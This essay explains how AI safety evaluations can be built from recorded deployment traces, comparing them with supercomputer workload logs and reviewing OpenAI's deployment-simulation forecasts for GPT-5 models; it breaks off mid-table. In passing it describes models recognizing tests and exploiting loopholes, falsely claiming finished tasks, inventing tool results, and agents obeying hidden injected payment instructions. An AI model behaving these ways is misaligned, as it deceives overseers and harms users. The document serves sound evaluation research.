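# Building AI safety evaluations from deployment traces: lessons from systems workload characterization

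## Workloads, traces and safety evaluations

A safety evaluation tests whether, or how often, an AI model does something harmful. Developers run these tests before they release a model, often on inputs they invented for the purpose. They can also take recorded conversations and work sessions that people had with an earlier model, put a new model in its place, and count the new model's failures. Computer systems researchers have tested new designs against records of what real machines had to do for decades. They call the study of such records workload characterization, and most of the basic terms come from it.

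### A shared supercomputer and its log

Suppose several hundred scientists share a supercomputer. They submit jobs, each consisting of a program and a request for some number of processors, and software called the scheduler decides when each job starts. The machine's workload is everything its users ask of it over a period, including the order, timing and content of the requests. The machine also keeps an accounting log, with one line per job recording who submitted it, when, how many processors it took and for how long. A trace is a record of a real workload, and this log is one example. It is partial because it contains only the fields someone chose to record.

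The operators now want to know whether a new scheduler would serve their users better. The old one starts jobs strictly in order of arrival. Say the machine has 100 processors, a running job occupies 60 of them for another four hours, and the next job in the queue needs 80. Although 40 processors are idle, that job has to wait, and so does every job behind it, including a small one that needs 30 processors for two hours. The new scheduler uses backfilling, so it starts the small job immediately on the idle processors, and that job finishes before the large one could have started. How much this helps depends on the workload. In *Resampling with Feedback*, the computer scientist Dror Feitelson describes the extreme case, in which every job needs more than half the processors. No two jobs can then run at the same time, so a test on such jobs would make backfilling look useless.

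The operators therefore need suitable jobs to test with. They can use synthetic tasks, which are test inputs that a person or program invented rather than recorded. They can also build a workload model, a statistical description of a workload, by fitting a distribution to each of the job sizes, run times and arrival times in the log, and then sample artificial jobs from those distributions. Or they can replay the log, which means feeding a recorded workload to a system other than the one it came from. Each job then arrives at the simulated scheduler at its recorded time, with its recorded size and run time.

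Feitelson (2002), in *Workload Modeling for Performance Evaluation*, compares replaying a trace with using a workload model. A replayed trace keeps all the complexity of the real workload, including features that nobody has noticed. But it is a single workload from one place and may reflect that place's oddities. For example, where the rules forbid jobs longer than four hours, users split long jobs into short ones, and the log shows only the pieces. A model contains only what its builder knew to include, but it lets an experimenter change one property at a time, or repeat the test on many similar workloads to see how much the result varies by chance.

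### From guesses to logs

In the 1980s, people who designed schedulers for parallel computers had no logs, so they assumed whatever workloads seemed reasonable. *The Forgotten Factor* (Feitelson, 2002) shows how these assumptions could affect a result. One scheme for allocating processors rounded every request up to the next power of two, so a job asking for 33 processors received 64 and left 31 idle. Its designers tested it on three guesses about job sizes: all sizes were equally likely, the probability of a size *s* was proportional to 1/*s* (which favors small jobs), or all sizes were powers of two. If all sizes are equally likely, rounding wastes about 25 percent of the processors on average, but the scheme recovered some of them, for a net loss of 20 percent. If all sizes are powers of two, rounding wastes nothing. The measured loss therefore depended on the assumed job sizes, and nobody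 knew which guess was closest to the truth.

For a survey in 1994, Feitelson classified the scheduling schemes of 76 systems and later noticed that practically every paper proposing a new scheme also showed that it was better than its competitors. In *Workload Modeling for Computer Systems Performance Evaluation* (2014), he attributes this to differing assumptions, including assumptions about the workload, and recalls concluding that understanding workloads might be more important than designing more schedulers. At about that time, Bill Nitzberg gave him job records from October to December 1993 for a 128-processor machine at NASA's Ames Research Center.

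Their paper, *Job characteristics of a production parallel scientific workload* (1995), was the first detailed analysis of its kind. Single-processor jobs outnumbered parallel jobs, but the parallel jobs used most of the machine's time. Users submitted many small jobs by day, at a peak rate of slightly less than one every two minutes, and a few large ones at night, which kept the machine busier. Larger jobs also ran longer on average, contrary to a common assumption that users add processors to finish the same work sooner. Logs from other sites then resolved the question of job sizes. *The Forgotten Factor* (Feitelson, 2002) surveys the evidence and reports that single-processor jobs typically made up 20 to 30 percent of the total, that over 80 percent of jobs used a power-of-two number of processors, and that many large machines never ran a job that filled them. The rounding scheme therefore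 suited real users, though the tests of the 1980s could not have shown this.

The NASA log is also an early example of a recording that needs interpretation. According to the Parallel Workloads Archive's notes on *The NASA Ames iPSC/860 log*, 24,025 of its 42,264 entries are runs of `pwd`, a trivial command that prints the name of the current directory. Staff ran it to check that the machine was still responding. The log also records only when each job started, not when it was submitted, so nobody can tell how long users waited. The `pwd` entries have a negligible effect on the total load. In the archive's list, *Logs of Real Parallel Workloads from Production Systems*, the share of the machine's capacity in use is 46.7 percent with them and 46.6 percent without them. But anyone who asks what a typical job looks like will get the wrong answer unless these entries are removed.

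The archive went online in December 1998 with six logs, including the NASA log, and has grown to 40. The largest, from a computing pool at Intel, holds more than 13 million jobs from about a month. *Experience with using the Parallel Workloads Archive* (Feitelson, Tsafrir and Krakov, 2014) describes the common format into which the archive's maintainers convert every log. Each job gets one line of numbers, with numerical codes replacing the names of users and programs. Hundreds of research papers have used these logs, and replaying them became the normal way to evaluate schedulers for parallel jobs.

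### Agents and their trajectories

A language model is a program that takes in text and produces text. In a chat, it takes turns with a user. An agent is a language model that can also act, using tools provided by the software around it. The model writes a request to open a file, run a command or search the web. The software carries out the request and returns the result as text, which the model uses to choose its next step. This loop may repeat dozens of times before the agent reports back. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, calls the surrounding software the agent harness and points out that testing an agent always means testing the model and harness together.

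A trajectory is the record of an agent's work on one task. It contains the user's and the agent's messages, the model's reasoning, and each tool call and result. For example, if a user asks a coding agent to fix a login page that accepts empty passwords, the trajectory shows the agent reasoning about the cause, reading a file, changing a few lines, running the tests, seeing one fail, making another change and telling the user that the page is fixed. Anthropic's guide treats "transcript", "trace" and "trajectory" as synonyms. By analogy with the job log, though, an agent's trace is the longer record, covering many users and tasks over weeks or months, and a trajectory is the part of it that covers one task.

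Even a full trajectory can leave out the outcome, which matters most. Anthropic distinguishes the trajectory from the outcome, which is the state of the world when the agent stops. For example, an agent may end by saying that it has booked a flight, but whether a reservation exists depends on what is in the airline's database.

### Three questions for a safety evaluation

Every automated evaluation has an input, a model's response to it, and a grader, which is a model or rule that labels the response as showing a given misbehavior or not. Evaluations with these parts can measure quite different things.

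One question is whether the model can do harm at all, such as by giving useful help to someone building a weapon or breaking into a network. To measure this capability, evaluators try to draw out the most that the model can do. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), a research agenda, treats capability as only half of a risk assessment, because the likelihood of harm also depends on the model's propensity to use what it can do. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) argues that propensity will matter increasingly as models improve, since lack of ability will stop them less often.

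Evaluators commonly test a model's propensity to misbehave under pressure. They build situations in which, for example, a user keeps insisting or the agent could reach its goal fastest by breaking a rule. Such a test can expose a serious weakness with few trials, but it does not measure how often the failure occurs in ordinary use. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, explain that stress tests examine situations that have a very small chance of arising in real traffic, and that evaluators need other evidence to estimate how often a misbehavior will occur after release.

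A little notation shows why the frequency question needs a workload. Let *w*(*x*) be the share of all turns in which users put the model in situation *x*, and let *m*(*x*) be the probability that the model misbehaves there. The misbehavior rate, the share of turns that show the misbehavior, is then

*r* = Σ *w*(*x*) · *m*(*x*),

summed over all situations. A stress test measures *m*(*x*) for a few values of *x* that the evaluator picked. Suppose that a model gives way in 20 percent of trials of some elaborate temptation, and that one real turn in 100,000 resembles it. That situation adds two failures per million turns. Suppose also that the model misreports its own work in 0.1 percent of routine coding requests, and that such requests make up a tenth of all turns. They add a hundred failures per million. The numbers are invented, but no amount of work on *m* alone would reveal the difference,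 because it lies largely in *w*. (The rate counts failures and does not weigh them. If the two rare failures are catastrophic and the hundred are a nuisance, the stress test was the more important one to run.)

Most safety evaluations provide little information about *w*. *Safe for Whom?* (2025) observes that they test single prompts and responses without regard to who is using the system, through what interface or for what purpose. Pre-release testing has also become less reliable, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), as models more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests. A deployment trace provides an estimate of *w* and also looks like real use. This is the reasoning behind deployment simulation, an OpenAI method that replays recorded conversations to forecast misbehavior rates. It keeps the first part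 of each conversation (the prefix) fixed and has the candidate model (the unreleased one being evaluated) write the next response.

### How agent traces differ from job logs

A row of numbers per job is enough to test a scheduler faithfully, because a scheduler treats two jobs that request 32 processors for an hour the same way, whatever they compute. But the content of an agent trace is language, and the safety of a response can depend on one word of the request or on something the user mentioned ten messages earlier. A dozen numerical fields can't capture enough of a conversation to judge it, so the evaluator has to keep the text and rely on a grader to read it.

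Traces that keep the text of conversations also keep private data. The Parallel Workloads Archive could protect its users fairly well by replacing names with codes, because the rest of each line held little besides times and quantities. In a conversation, the content itself is sensitive, such as an illness, a quarrel at work or a company's unreleased code. OpenAI says this is why laboratories usually cannot share real conversations with outside researchers. Those researchers therefore mostly have to trust a misbehavior rate calculated from private traces, whereas anyone can check a scheduling result based on a public log.

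Agents' actions also directly affect their environment and the systems they connect to, which *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) identifies as what separates agents from earlier generative models. A simulator can replay an hour-long job just by marking some processors as busy for that hour, but to replay an agent's session, somebody has to supply the files, websites and databases that the agent will try to use, in the state they were in at the time. If the new model runs a command that the old one never ran, the recording contains no result for it.

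The last difference, which may be the most awkward, is that a model helps produce its own workload. On the supercomputer, users chose the jobs and the scheduler mainly affected when they ran, though it also had some influence on what users submitted next, which matters a good deal. In a chat log, each user message after the first responds to what the model has just written. In an agent's trajectory, the user may contribute only the opening request, and nearly everything after it comes from the model or the tools it called. A candidate model that takes over partway through therefore starts from another model's plan, tone and mistakes.

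These differences bear on four distortions that can make a trace unrepresentative of deployment: replay, sampling, drift and privacy filtering. Shmueli and Feitelson found in *Using Site-Level Modeling to Evaluate the Performance of Parallel System Schedulers* that replaying a recorded job stream, without letting the simulated users react to the new scheduler, can make predictions wrong by hundreds of percent. Replaying recorded conversations has the same defect wherever users would have answered the new model differently. Sampling is a problem because evaluators run and grade only part of a large trace, and the failures they most want to find may be too rare to appear in that part. Drift is change in the workload or its surroundings between recording and deployment, as when users learn to give a model longer tasks or a website that an agent relied on changes its layout. Privacy filtering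 removes users, sessions or details to protect the people in a trace, which can remove whole kinds of use. Williams and colleagues, for example, excluded business customers, temporary chats and everyone who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve its models, and people who guard their privacy may well use a model for different things than people who do not.

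## What a representative workload is

Replay, sampling, drift and privacy filtering can each make a trace unrepresentative, but whether they do depends on what the evaluator wants to find out. Feitelson calls a workload representative if evaluating with it produces the same results as evaluating with the real workloads would. For a safety evaluation, a set of recorded conversations is representative if evaluating with it produces the same answer to a stated question as the real deployment would.

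The question belongs in the definition because results depend on the system under test and on what the evaluator measures. For example, browsers and intermediate machines keep copies of popular web pages in caches, so many requests never reach the server that holds the original. The server's log is the right record for measuring the server's load, but it is misleading for someone designing a cache because it omits most of the repeated requests that a cache would answer.

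A test can also rank two systems correctly on a workload that gives the wrong speed for both. Suppose the operators of the shared supercomputer compare two schedulers by replaying a log in which every duration, from run times to the gaps between jobs, is twice what it will be next year. Each scheduler makes the same decisions as it would on next year's jobs, but at half the pace. Every wait is twice as long as it will be next year, but the comparison between the schedulers is still right. The log is therefore representative for finding out which scheduler keeps users waiting less, but not for predicting how long they will wait. According to Feitelson, performance evaluations typically need only the comparison.

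AI agents show a similar pattern. In *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents*, Ndzomga (2026) used results on a subset of tasks to predict results on whole benchmarks, covering eight benchmarks and 33 scaffolds (also called harnesses). Predictions of absolute scores got worse when the scaffold changed, but predictions of the ranking stayed stable. Ndzomga recommends a subset containing only tasks that between 30 and 70 percent of earlier attempts solved. This subset ranks agents well with 44 to 70 percent fewer tasks, but it doesn't show an agent's overall success rate because it leaves out the easiest and hardest tasks. A developer can use a ranking to choose between two candidate models, but needs the overall success rate to decide whether either is safe enough to release.

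### Details that change the result

A workload can also produce the wrong ranking. Suppose the large job in the earlier backfilling example takes four hours, like the running one. If the jobs run in strict order of arrival, the large job starts after four hours and the small one after eight, so the three jobs wait four hours on average. With backfilling, the small job starts at once and the average wait falls to an hour and twenty minutes. But if the small job needs 51 processors instead of 30, it no longer fits on the 40 idle ones, and backfilling doesn't shorten the wait. Nor does it help in Feitelson's extreme case, where every job needs more than half the machine. At a site whose users submit only such jobs, it would be correct to conclude that backfilling is useless.

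Feitelson reports that users' estimates of how long their jobs will run are very inaccurate, and that the inaccuracy affects the results of scheduling simulations. These estimates had seemed much less important to get right than job sizes. A backfilling scheduler uses them to check whether a small job will finish before the next large one can start, and it kills jobs that overrun. Simulations were often run with perfect estimates, on the reasoning that users would be accurate because a short estimate gets a job started sooner and one that is too short gets it killed. In practice, users choose round figures such as 30 minutes or two hours, and they often ask for the maximum allowed so as not to lose the job.

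The accuracy of the estimates can even reverse the ranking of two schedulers. Of the two common variants of backfilling, EASY reserves a start time only for the first job in the queue, while conservative backfilling reserves one for every queued job. Feitelson compared them by average slowdown, which is a job's total time in the system divided by its run time. EASY did better when the estimates were inaccurate, but conservative backfilling did better when they were accurate, at least at some loads. With accurate estimates the schedule has few large gaps, and the conservative scheduler, which must respect every reservation, lets fewer long jobs that use few processors start ahead of their turn. Those jobs wait longer, but short jobs wait behind them less often, and short jobs affect the average most. An hour's wait gives a one-minute job a slowdown of 61 and a ten-hour job a slowdown of 1.1.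 An experimenter who replayed a real log but replaced only the estimates with a plausible assumption could therefore have recommended the wrong scheduler.

For agents, tool failures may be a detail of this kind. Williams and colleagues observe that unexpected failures, such as a service that briefly stops responding, often lead a model to misbehave. A test environment in which every tool works could therefore make the model look safer than it is.

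Feitelson describes an idealized procedure for finding the details that matter. The experimenter builds a workload model from a short list of attributes, simulates the system on both the model and the real workload, and adds attributes until the results agree. This works only for one system and one metric at a time, so he considers it impractical in general. Researchers usually settle for a workload that looks like the real one, with the same distributions and correlations.

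### The gap between benchmarks and deployment

Recent work on agents contains both ideas, resemblance and sameness of results. *RealClawBench* (2026) measures resemblance by comparing existing agent benchmarks with 76,155 recorded sessions of OpenClaw, a software agent, and calls the difference the realism gap. It compares the mix of task categories and uses eight yes-or-no rules to check each instruction for signs of real use, such as a reference to the user's own files or an explicit constraint. The benchmarks differ from the sessions in both respects, and many contain too few requests that depend on local files or the current state of the machine. In a survey for *AlphaEval* (2026), 63 percent of 27 AI product companies had little confidence that model updates improve their products. *AlphaEval* tries to narrow the realism gap with 94 tasks built from the requirements of companies that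 use agents in their business. These requirements may still differ from a log, since they describe what a company wants an agent to do and a log records what people ask of it.

Measuring how closely a test set resembles deployment traffic does not give the error in a safety result. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) describes a model that fails only on one kind of request, which is almost absent from the test but makes up almost all of the deployment traffic. However many test prompts the model passes, the result puts no upper limit on its failure rate in deployment without a further assumption linking the two distributions. A test set can also look nothing like real traffic and still produce the right failure rate because it contains the few features that matter.

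Definitions based on results avoid this problem, but they are harder to apply. *Beyond Benchmark Islands* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent's trustworthiness as its average measured behavior over the situations it meets in deployment, weighted by how often they arise. A benchmark averages over a different, narrower distribution that covers few rare cases. The paper calls this mismatch the representativeness gap and argues that the difficulty of choosing the right distribution now limits agent evaluation more than the difficulty of choosing the right metric.

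*A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (2026) turns the gap into a number. Let *J*<sub>dep</sub>(*A*) be agent *A*'s expected score on deployment tasks and *J*<sub>eval</sub>(*A*) its expected score on evaluation tasks. The discrepancy is

*η* = max |*J*<sub>dep</sub>(*A*) − *J*<sub>eval</sub>(*A*)|,

where the maximum (strictly, the supremum) runs over the current agent and every successor that might replace it. Taking the worst case is sensible for safety, because a test set can give the right score for the released model and the wrong one for the candidate. The definition also clarifies the difference between ranking and measuring. Each score is off by at most *η*, so if one agent leads another by more than 2*η* in the evaluation, it leads in deployment too. But a small *η* is not necessary for a correct ranking. An evaluation that overrates every agent by ten points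 has an *η* of ten and never puts two agents in the wrong order. The difficulty is that nobody can calculate *η* for a new agent without knowing its score in deployment, which is what the evaluation was supposed to predict.

### Frequency, probability and severity

To get from the misbehavior rate to a risk, each failure needs a weight. Let *s*(*x*) be the severity of a failure in situation *x*, in any unit of harm that allows comparison. With *w* for frequency and *m* for the probability of misbehavior, as before, the expected harm per turn is

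*R* = Σ *w*(*x*) · *m*(*x*) · *s*(*x*).

In one invented example, a coding agent tells the user that it ran the tests when it did not. In another, the agent misunderstands a request to clean up old files and deletes a company's only copy of its customer database.

| | False test report | Deleted database |
|---|---|---|
| Share of turns in which the situation arises | 1 in 10 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Probability of failure in that situation | 1% | 1% |
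| Failures per million turns | 1,000 | 0.1 |
| Severity of one failure | 1 | 100,000 |
| Expected harm per million turns | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Expected failures in a sample of 100,000 turns | 100 | 0.01 |

A random sample of 100,000 turns mirrors the frequencies in deployment, and it estimates the first failure well. The evaluator expects about 100 false reports, and chance typically moves the count by about ten in either direction. The same sample is nearly useless for the second failure. About 99 in 100 such samples contain no deletion, so an estimate from one of them omits ten elevenths of the total risk. Nearly all the others contain exactly one deletion, which makes the estimated rate 100 times too high. These errors would average out over many samples, but a developer usually has only one. It can help to sample dangerous situations more often than they occur and then correct the estimate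 for the oversampling.

In a stress test, the evaluator deliberately builds the cleanup situation, runs it 1,000 times with a disposable database, and expects to see about ten deletions. That gives a usable estimate of *m* but no estimate of *w*. A trace can supply *w*, because ambiguous cleanup requests are far more common than the deletions that follow from them. A log of 100 million turns would contain about 1,000 such requests, and finding them doesn't require the candidate model. Multiplying the two estimates gives a much better estimate of the overall deletion rate than either method would alone, provided that the staged situation resembles the recorded ones.

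Severity is the hardest of the three factors to measure, and evaluators mostly assign it by judgment. Qi and colleagues gave each of 24 invented scenarios a severity from 1 to 5 and tested a small open model, Qwen3-8B, on them. The model failed in four scenarios (16.7 percent), which accounted for 17 of the 81 severity points and gave a risk-weighted failure score of 0.21. After the researchers marked tool results as untrusted and blocked unapproved risky actions, it failed in one scenario and the score fell to 0.062. Neither score measures deployment risk, because the calculation includes *m* and *s* but no measured *w*. A five-point scale also makes the most severe failure count only five times as much as the mildest, whereas the ratio in the table above is 100,000.

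### The argument for using traces

The case for estimating deployment risk from traces can be written as an argument with four premises:

1. The question is how often a given failure will occur in deployment.
2. The recorded inputs resemble the inputs that the candidate model will receive.
3. On those inputs, the candidate behaves as it would in deployment.
4. The grader detects the failure when it occurs, and does not report it otherwise.

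If all four premises hold, the misbehavior rate on the trace is a good estimate of the rate after release. Premise 2 is false if the sample is too small or unrepresentative by chance, if usage has changed since the recording, or if privacy rules have removed an important group of users. Premise 3 is false if the old model's words in the prefix steer the candidate, if simulated tools behave differently from real ones, or if the candidate recognizes the test. Premise 4 is false if the grader misses subtle failures or flags acceptable answers. Even when some premises are false, the estimate may be right because errors in opposite directions can partly cancel, as Williams and colleagues found in their forecasts. But that would be luck, and it gives no reason to trust the next estimate.

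Premise 1 concerns the evaluator's purpose, so better data cannot make it true. It is false, for example, when the question is whether a model can do something at all. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) recommends choosing the goal of an analysis first, because the goal determines how much proof is needed. Someone who searches agents' logs for deleted databases may need only a few confirmed incidents, and should worry mainly about overlooking some. A sample with a far higher failure rate than ordinary use would suit this purpose well.

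Sometimes *w* is not a fixed quantity that we can measure, so not every question about risk is a question about frequency, even though *w* appears in the formula for *R*. Questions about the risk of accidents do seem to be questions about frequency. The deleted database is a failure whose frequency matters a great deal, and the difficulty there is the size of the sample.

### Three hard cases

Suppose a shopping agent could previously only recommend products, and its developer now lets it pay for them. The old trace contains no payments, so the recorded *w* is zero for every payment situation, and replaying more sessions would not change that. Williams and colleagues warn that their results are not evidence that the method works after a sudden change in what a model can do. The old log may contain requests to buy something, which the agent had to decline, but these are a poor guide to future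 demand because people stop asking for what a system cannot do. Feitelson describes a similar effect on a Cray T3D supercomputer at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory. Its users submitted small jobs while the scheduler handled large ones badly, and soon submitted larger jobs once a new scheduler favored them.

How often the agent will misuse its payment access is a good question, so premise 1 holds and premise 2 fails. For truly new systems, Feitelson recommends predicting the space of possible workloads and sampling it thoroughly, using patterns from known workloads as a guide. Here, evaluators would write tasks in which the agent might pay twice, pay the wrong seller, or obey a payment instruction hidden in a web page. These tasks would cover only what their designers thought of. The old trace remains useful for the agent's other work, unless the new ability changes that work too.

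If an attacker appears once a year, a one-month trace has about a one in twelve chance of including the attack, and a full-year trace would contain roughly one, aimed at the old model's weaknesses. More importantly, an attacker looks for situations in which *m* is high. If the developer closes one weakness, attacks on it become rarer and attacks on those that remain become more common. The frequency *w* then depends on *m*, so it can't be measured from a recording made with another model. Premise 1 requires a value of *w* that is independent of the candidate, and no such value exists. It is more useful to ask whether a determined attacker could succeed.

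Kaur calculates how much a single well-designed attack can reveal about whether a model is vulnerable. In the example, a skilled tester's campaign breaks 90 percent of vulnerable models and 10 percent of sound ones. If it fails against the candidate, the odds that the candidate is vulnerable fall by a factor of nine. With a fixed list of prompts, on which a vulnerable model fails once in 1,000 and a sound one once in 2,000, it would take about 4,400 prompts without a failure to shift the odds as much. Kaur chose these rates for illustration, and the advantage disappears if the campaign breaks sound models as often as vulnerable ones. To learn how often a campaign breaks vulnerable models, testers have to try it on a model they know to be vulnerable, and laboratories almost never report that rate. A campaign of 100 probes, each adapted to the previous answer, also counts as only one trial.

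Such a test can also differ from ordinary traffic without being a worse test, because it may still resemble real attacks. Kaur compared two collections of harmful prompts, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real chatbot queries. On one measure of textual similarity, the harmful prompts scored 0.18 against one another and 0.057 against the real queries. Those queries came from ordinary users, so the result doesn't show how similar the prompts are to real attacks. Kaur knows of no large public collection of attack traffic that would allow that comparison.

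The third case is a car's crash test. Almost no car journey ends in a collision with a wall, so a random sample of journeys would reveal very little about whether the seat belts work. The test is useful because it is unrepresentative of driving. It shows what happens to the passengers if there is a collision, so in the notation above it measures *m* and *s* and ignores *w*. The equivalent in systems research is the microbenchmark, a small program that measures one feature, such as memory speed, and that Feitelson describes as having no pretense of representing real workloads.

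The definition of representativeness also applies here. Engineers must be able to draw the same conclusion from a crash test as they would from a real collision, so the test must be representative of collisions, though not of journeys. If the dummy weighs half as much as a person, or the sensors miss a broken rib, the test is not representative. Likewise, if a stress test for an agent uses a database so obviously fake that the model readily deletes it, the developer learns little about what the model would do with a real one.

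## Testing representativeness by forecasting deployment

A developer can measure the gap between a model's score in an evaluation and its score in deployment only after releasing that model, and only if someone recorded the evaluation's prediction beforehand. The developer can then measure how representative the evaluation is by its predictive validity, which is how closely its predictions match what happens after release. An entrance exam, for example, has predictive validity if it predicts students' later grades.

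A realistic-looking test can be a poor forecast of deployment. In August 2026, OpenAI tested an updated version of its model GPT-5.6 Sol on long conversations with a simulated adversarial user. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the system card for that update (a safety document published with a model), reports that 90.1 percent of responses about self-harm were acceptable, a statistically significant drop from 96.7 percent for the model then in use. But when OpenAI tried the new model in online experiments, undesirable responses about self-harm did not increase. The test seems to have wrongly predicted a decline in ordinary use, though it may still be right about difficult conversations, which it was designed to simulate.

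### From recorded conversations to a forecast

Deployment simulation produces forecasts that a developer can check in this way. OpenAI first draws a uniform random sample of user messages from recent conversations with the current model. For each message, it keeps a prefix, which is the conversation up to and including that message. Suppose a user asked for a summary of a report, received one, and then asked whether the model had checked the figures. If the sample contains the second message, the prefix consists of the request, the summary and the question. The candidate model then writes its own answer to the question. The simulation stops there, because simulating further turns did not noticeably improve the estimates in preliminary experiments.

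An automated audit then searches the new responses for kinds of misbehavior that nobody is tracking yet, and the researchers add any important ones to their list. For each category on the list, they write a grader, which here is a prompt that tells a language model what to look for. They then freeze the grader so that nobody can change the definition of a failure after seeing the results. Williams and colleagues write *r<sub>c</sub>*(*X* → *Y*) for the share of responses that the grader flags in category *c* when candidate *X* answers prefixes from the deployment of model *Y*. This share is the forecast of *r<sub>c</sub>*(*X*), the rate in *X*'s own deployment. If the grader flags 30 of 200,000 responses, the forecast is 15 per 100,000 turns.

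After release, the researchers run the same graders on real conversations with *X*. They check whether the list lacked any important kind of misbehavior, whether each known rate moved in the predicted direction, and how close the predicted rates were to the observed ones.

OpenAI researchers described an earlier version of the method in the December 2025 blog post *Sidestepping evaluation awareness and anticipating misalignment with production evaluations*. The 2026 study uses slightly refined versions of the post's misalignment categories. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) reports only that the earlier method could predict whether a rate would rise very significantly. The card also includes pilot forecasts for GPT-5.4, such as an estimate that 99.9534 percent of the model's outputs would comply with OpenAI's harassment policy, which implies about 47 violations per 100,000 outputs.

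### The GPT-5 study and its measure of error

The main test of the method covers the Thinking versions of OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, which reason before they answer. The data comprise about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, about 700,000 with GPT-5.4 and 200,000 with each of the others. Each forecast takes its prefixes from an earlier deployment, so the four deployments allow three forecasts. The researchers made the forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 retrospectively, when the outcomes already existed.

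The study tracks 20 categories of misbehavior. Eleven concern disallowed content and sensitive conversations, such as harassment, help with violent crime, or responses that reinforce a user's delusions. Most of the other nine concern honesty. Examples include false claims of having finished a task, invented tool results, and statements presented as true that contradict the model's own reasoning. The grader, GPT-5 Thinking, labeled only the last response in each conversation, and it also read the model's reasoning for the misalignment categories.

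Williams and colleagues mostly measure accuracy by multiplicative error. For a forecast *f* and a realized rate *r*, it is

*e* = max(*f*/*r*, *r*/*f*).

A perfect forecast has an error of 1. If the realized rate is 10 per 100,000, a forecast of 15 and a forecast of 6.67 both have an error of 1.5. A ratio suits these data because the rates for GPT-5.4 ranged from about 2 to more than 300 per 100,000. Overestimating by 9 per 100,000 would hardly matter at a rate of 300, but at a rate of 2 it would make the forecast more than five times too high. To keep the ratio finite when a category has no cases, the researchers add half a case to every count and one to every sample size.

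OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that its forecasts were off by a median factor of 1.5 overall, and by as much as a factor of 21 for GPT-5.4.

### Baselines and preregistration

An error of 1.5 is impressive only if simpler methods do worse, so the study compares the simulation with two baselines. The first assumes that every rate will stay the same as in the previous deployment, which requires no access to the new model. The second uses OpenAI's Challenging Prompts, a set of real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. These prompts cover only nine of the 20 categories, all nine of which concern disallowed content.

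The researchers used failure rates on hard prompts to forecast failure rates in deployment. For each category, they fitted a straight line to data from the three earlier models, relating the logarithm of a model's failure rate on the hard prompts to the logarithm of its rate in deployment. They then used the line to forecast GPT-5.4's deployment rate. Williams and colleagues consider this a strong baseline. It looks rather fragile for predicting rates, since a line with two free parameters fits three points easily, and OpenAI warns in its system cards that error rates on these prompts do not represent average traffic.

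The researchers preregistered the GPT-5.4 forecasts, publicly committing to their predictions and scoring method before they saw the results. Without this commitment, a team can try several analyses and report the most favorable one, even unintentionally. The registration fixed the categories, the statistical tests and a two-week measurement window that opened a week after release. In it, the researchers predicted that the simulation would beat both baselines and that no new kind of misalignment would occur above a certain rate.

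The paper dates the first registration to March 6, 2026, before the model's release. The system card is dated March 5. Time zones may explain the difference, and the measurement window had not begun on either date. After release, the team made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on April 20, leaving the categories, window, hypotheses and tests unchanged. Nobody on the team looked at the measured outcomes until April 21, so the new forecasts were outcome-blinded.

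Blinding prevents researchers from tuning forecasts to the outcomes. But a blinded forecast is weaker evidence than one made before release, because the outcomes already exist and outsiders have to trust that nobody looked at them. The April forecasts also came too late to inform the decision to release GPT-5.4. The revision did not improve every forecast. For harassment, the revised forecast was 36.5 per 100,000, further from the measured 63.4 than the 47 implied by the March system card.

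The researchers found two mistakes after seeing the outcomes. They had calculated the hard-prompt baseline incorrectly, and correcting it made that baseline stronger. They had also entered GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7. GPT-5.4's measured rate was 322.3, so the wrong figure had made the assumption that rates would stay the same look much less accurate than it was. Both corrections made the simulation look worse by comparison, so the team was probably not looking for a better result, but the corrected analysis is no longer blinded.

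### Did the rates move in the predicted direction?

A developer deciding on a release may mainly want to know which misbehaviors will become more common. Across three forecasts of nine disallowed-content categories, Williams and colleagues found 13 cases in which the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation predicted the direction of change correctly in 12 of these cases, while the hard prompts did so in 7. The simulation's one error was predicting that disallowed sexual content would fall in GPT-5.2, when it rose from 53.0 to 88.7 per 100,000. Across all 20 categories, the simulation predicted the direction correctly for 84 percent of changes this large.

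Three of the hard prompts' six errors came from the extremism category. None of the models failed any of the extremism prompts, so that test predicted no change each time, and the researchers counted a tie as wrong. A test that every model passes does have a real weakness, since it cannot reveal a change in either direction. But without extremism, the simulation scores 9 of 10 and the hard prompts score 7 of 10, so this one category accounts for three points of the five-point gap between their full scores of 12 and 7.

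The researchers could also identify the large changes only afterwards. In the 14 cases with smaller changes, the simulation was right 8 times and the hard prompts 9 times, about as often as random guessing would be. Small changes matter less, and chance alone can reverse them. But a developer who sees a predicted increase before release does not yet know whether the actual change will be large or small.

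### Did the forecasts beat simple assumptions about rates?

Across the 60 combinations of category and release, the logarithms of predicted and realized rates had a correlation of 0.91. This shows that the simulation can tell common misbehaviors from rare ones, but common misbehaviors tend to stay common from one release to the next, so it doesn't show that the simulation can predict what a new model will change. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for a forecast that assumes unchanged rates. The median multiplicative error is about 1.5 for both.

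The registered tests use a different score, which measures how surprising the outcome would be if the forecast were correct. If the grader flags *K* of *N* responses and the forecast was *p*, the score is

*L* = −[*K* ln *p* + (*N* − *K*) ln(1 − *p*)] / *N*,

and lower is better. To compare two methods, the researchers calculated the difference between their scores in each category. They then reversed the signs of these differences in every possible combination. The *p*-value is the share of combinations in which the average favors the simulation at least as much as it really did, so a small value means that luck would rarely produce such an advantage. The table shows in how many categories the simulation had the better score at each stage.

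| Stage | Against unchanged rates | Against hard prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts of March 6 | 11 of 20 (*p* = 0.64) | 7 of 9 (*p* = 0.13) |
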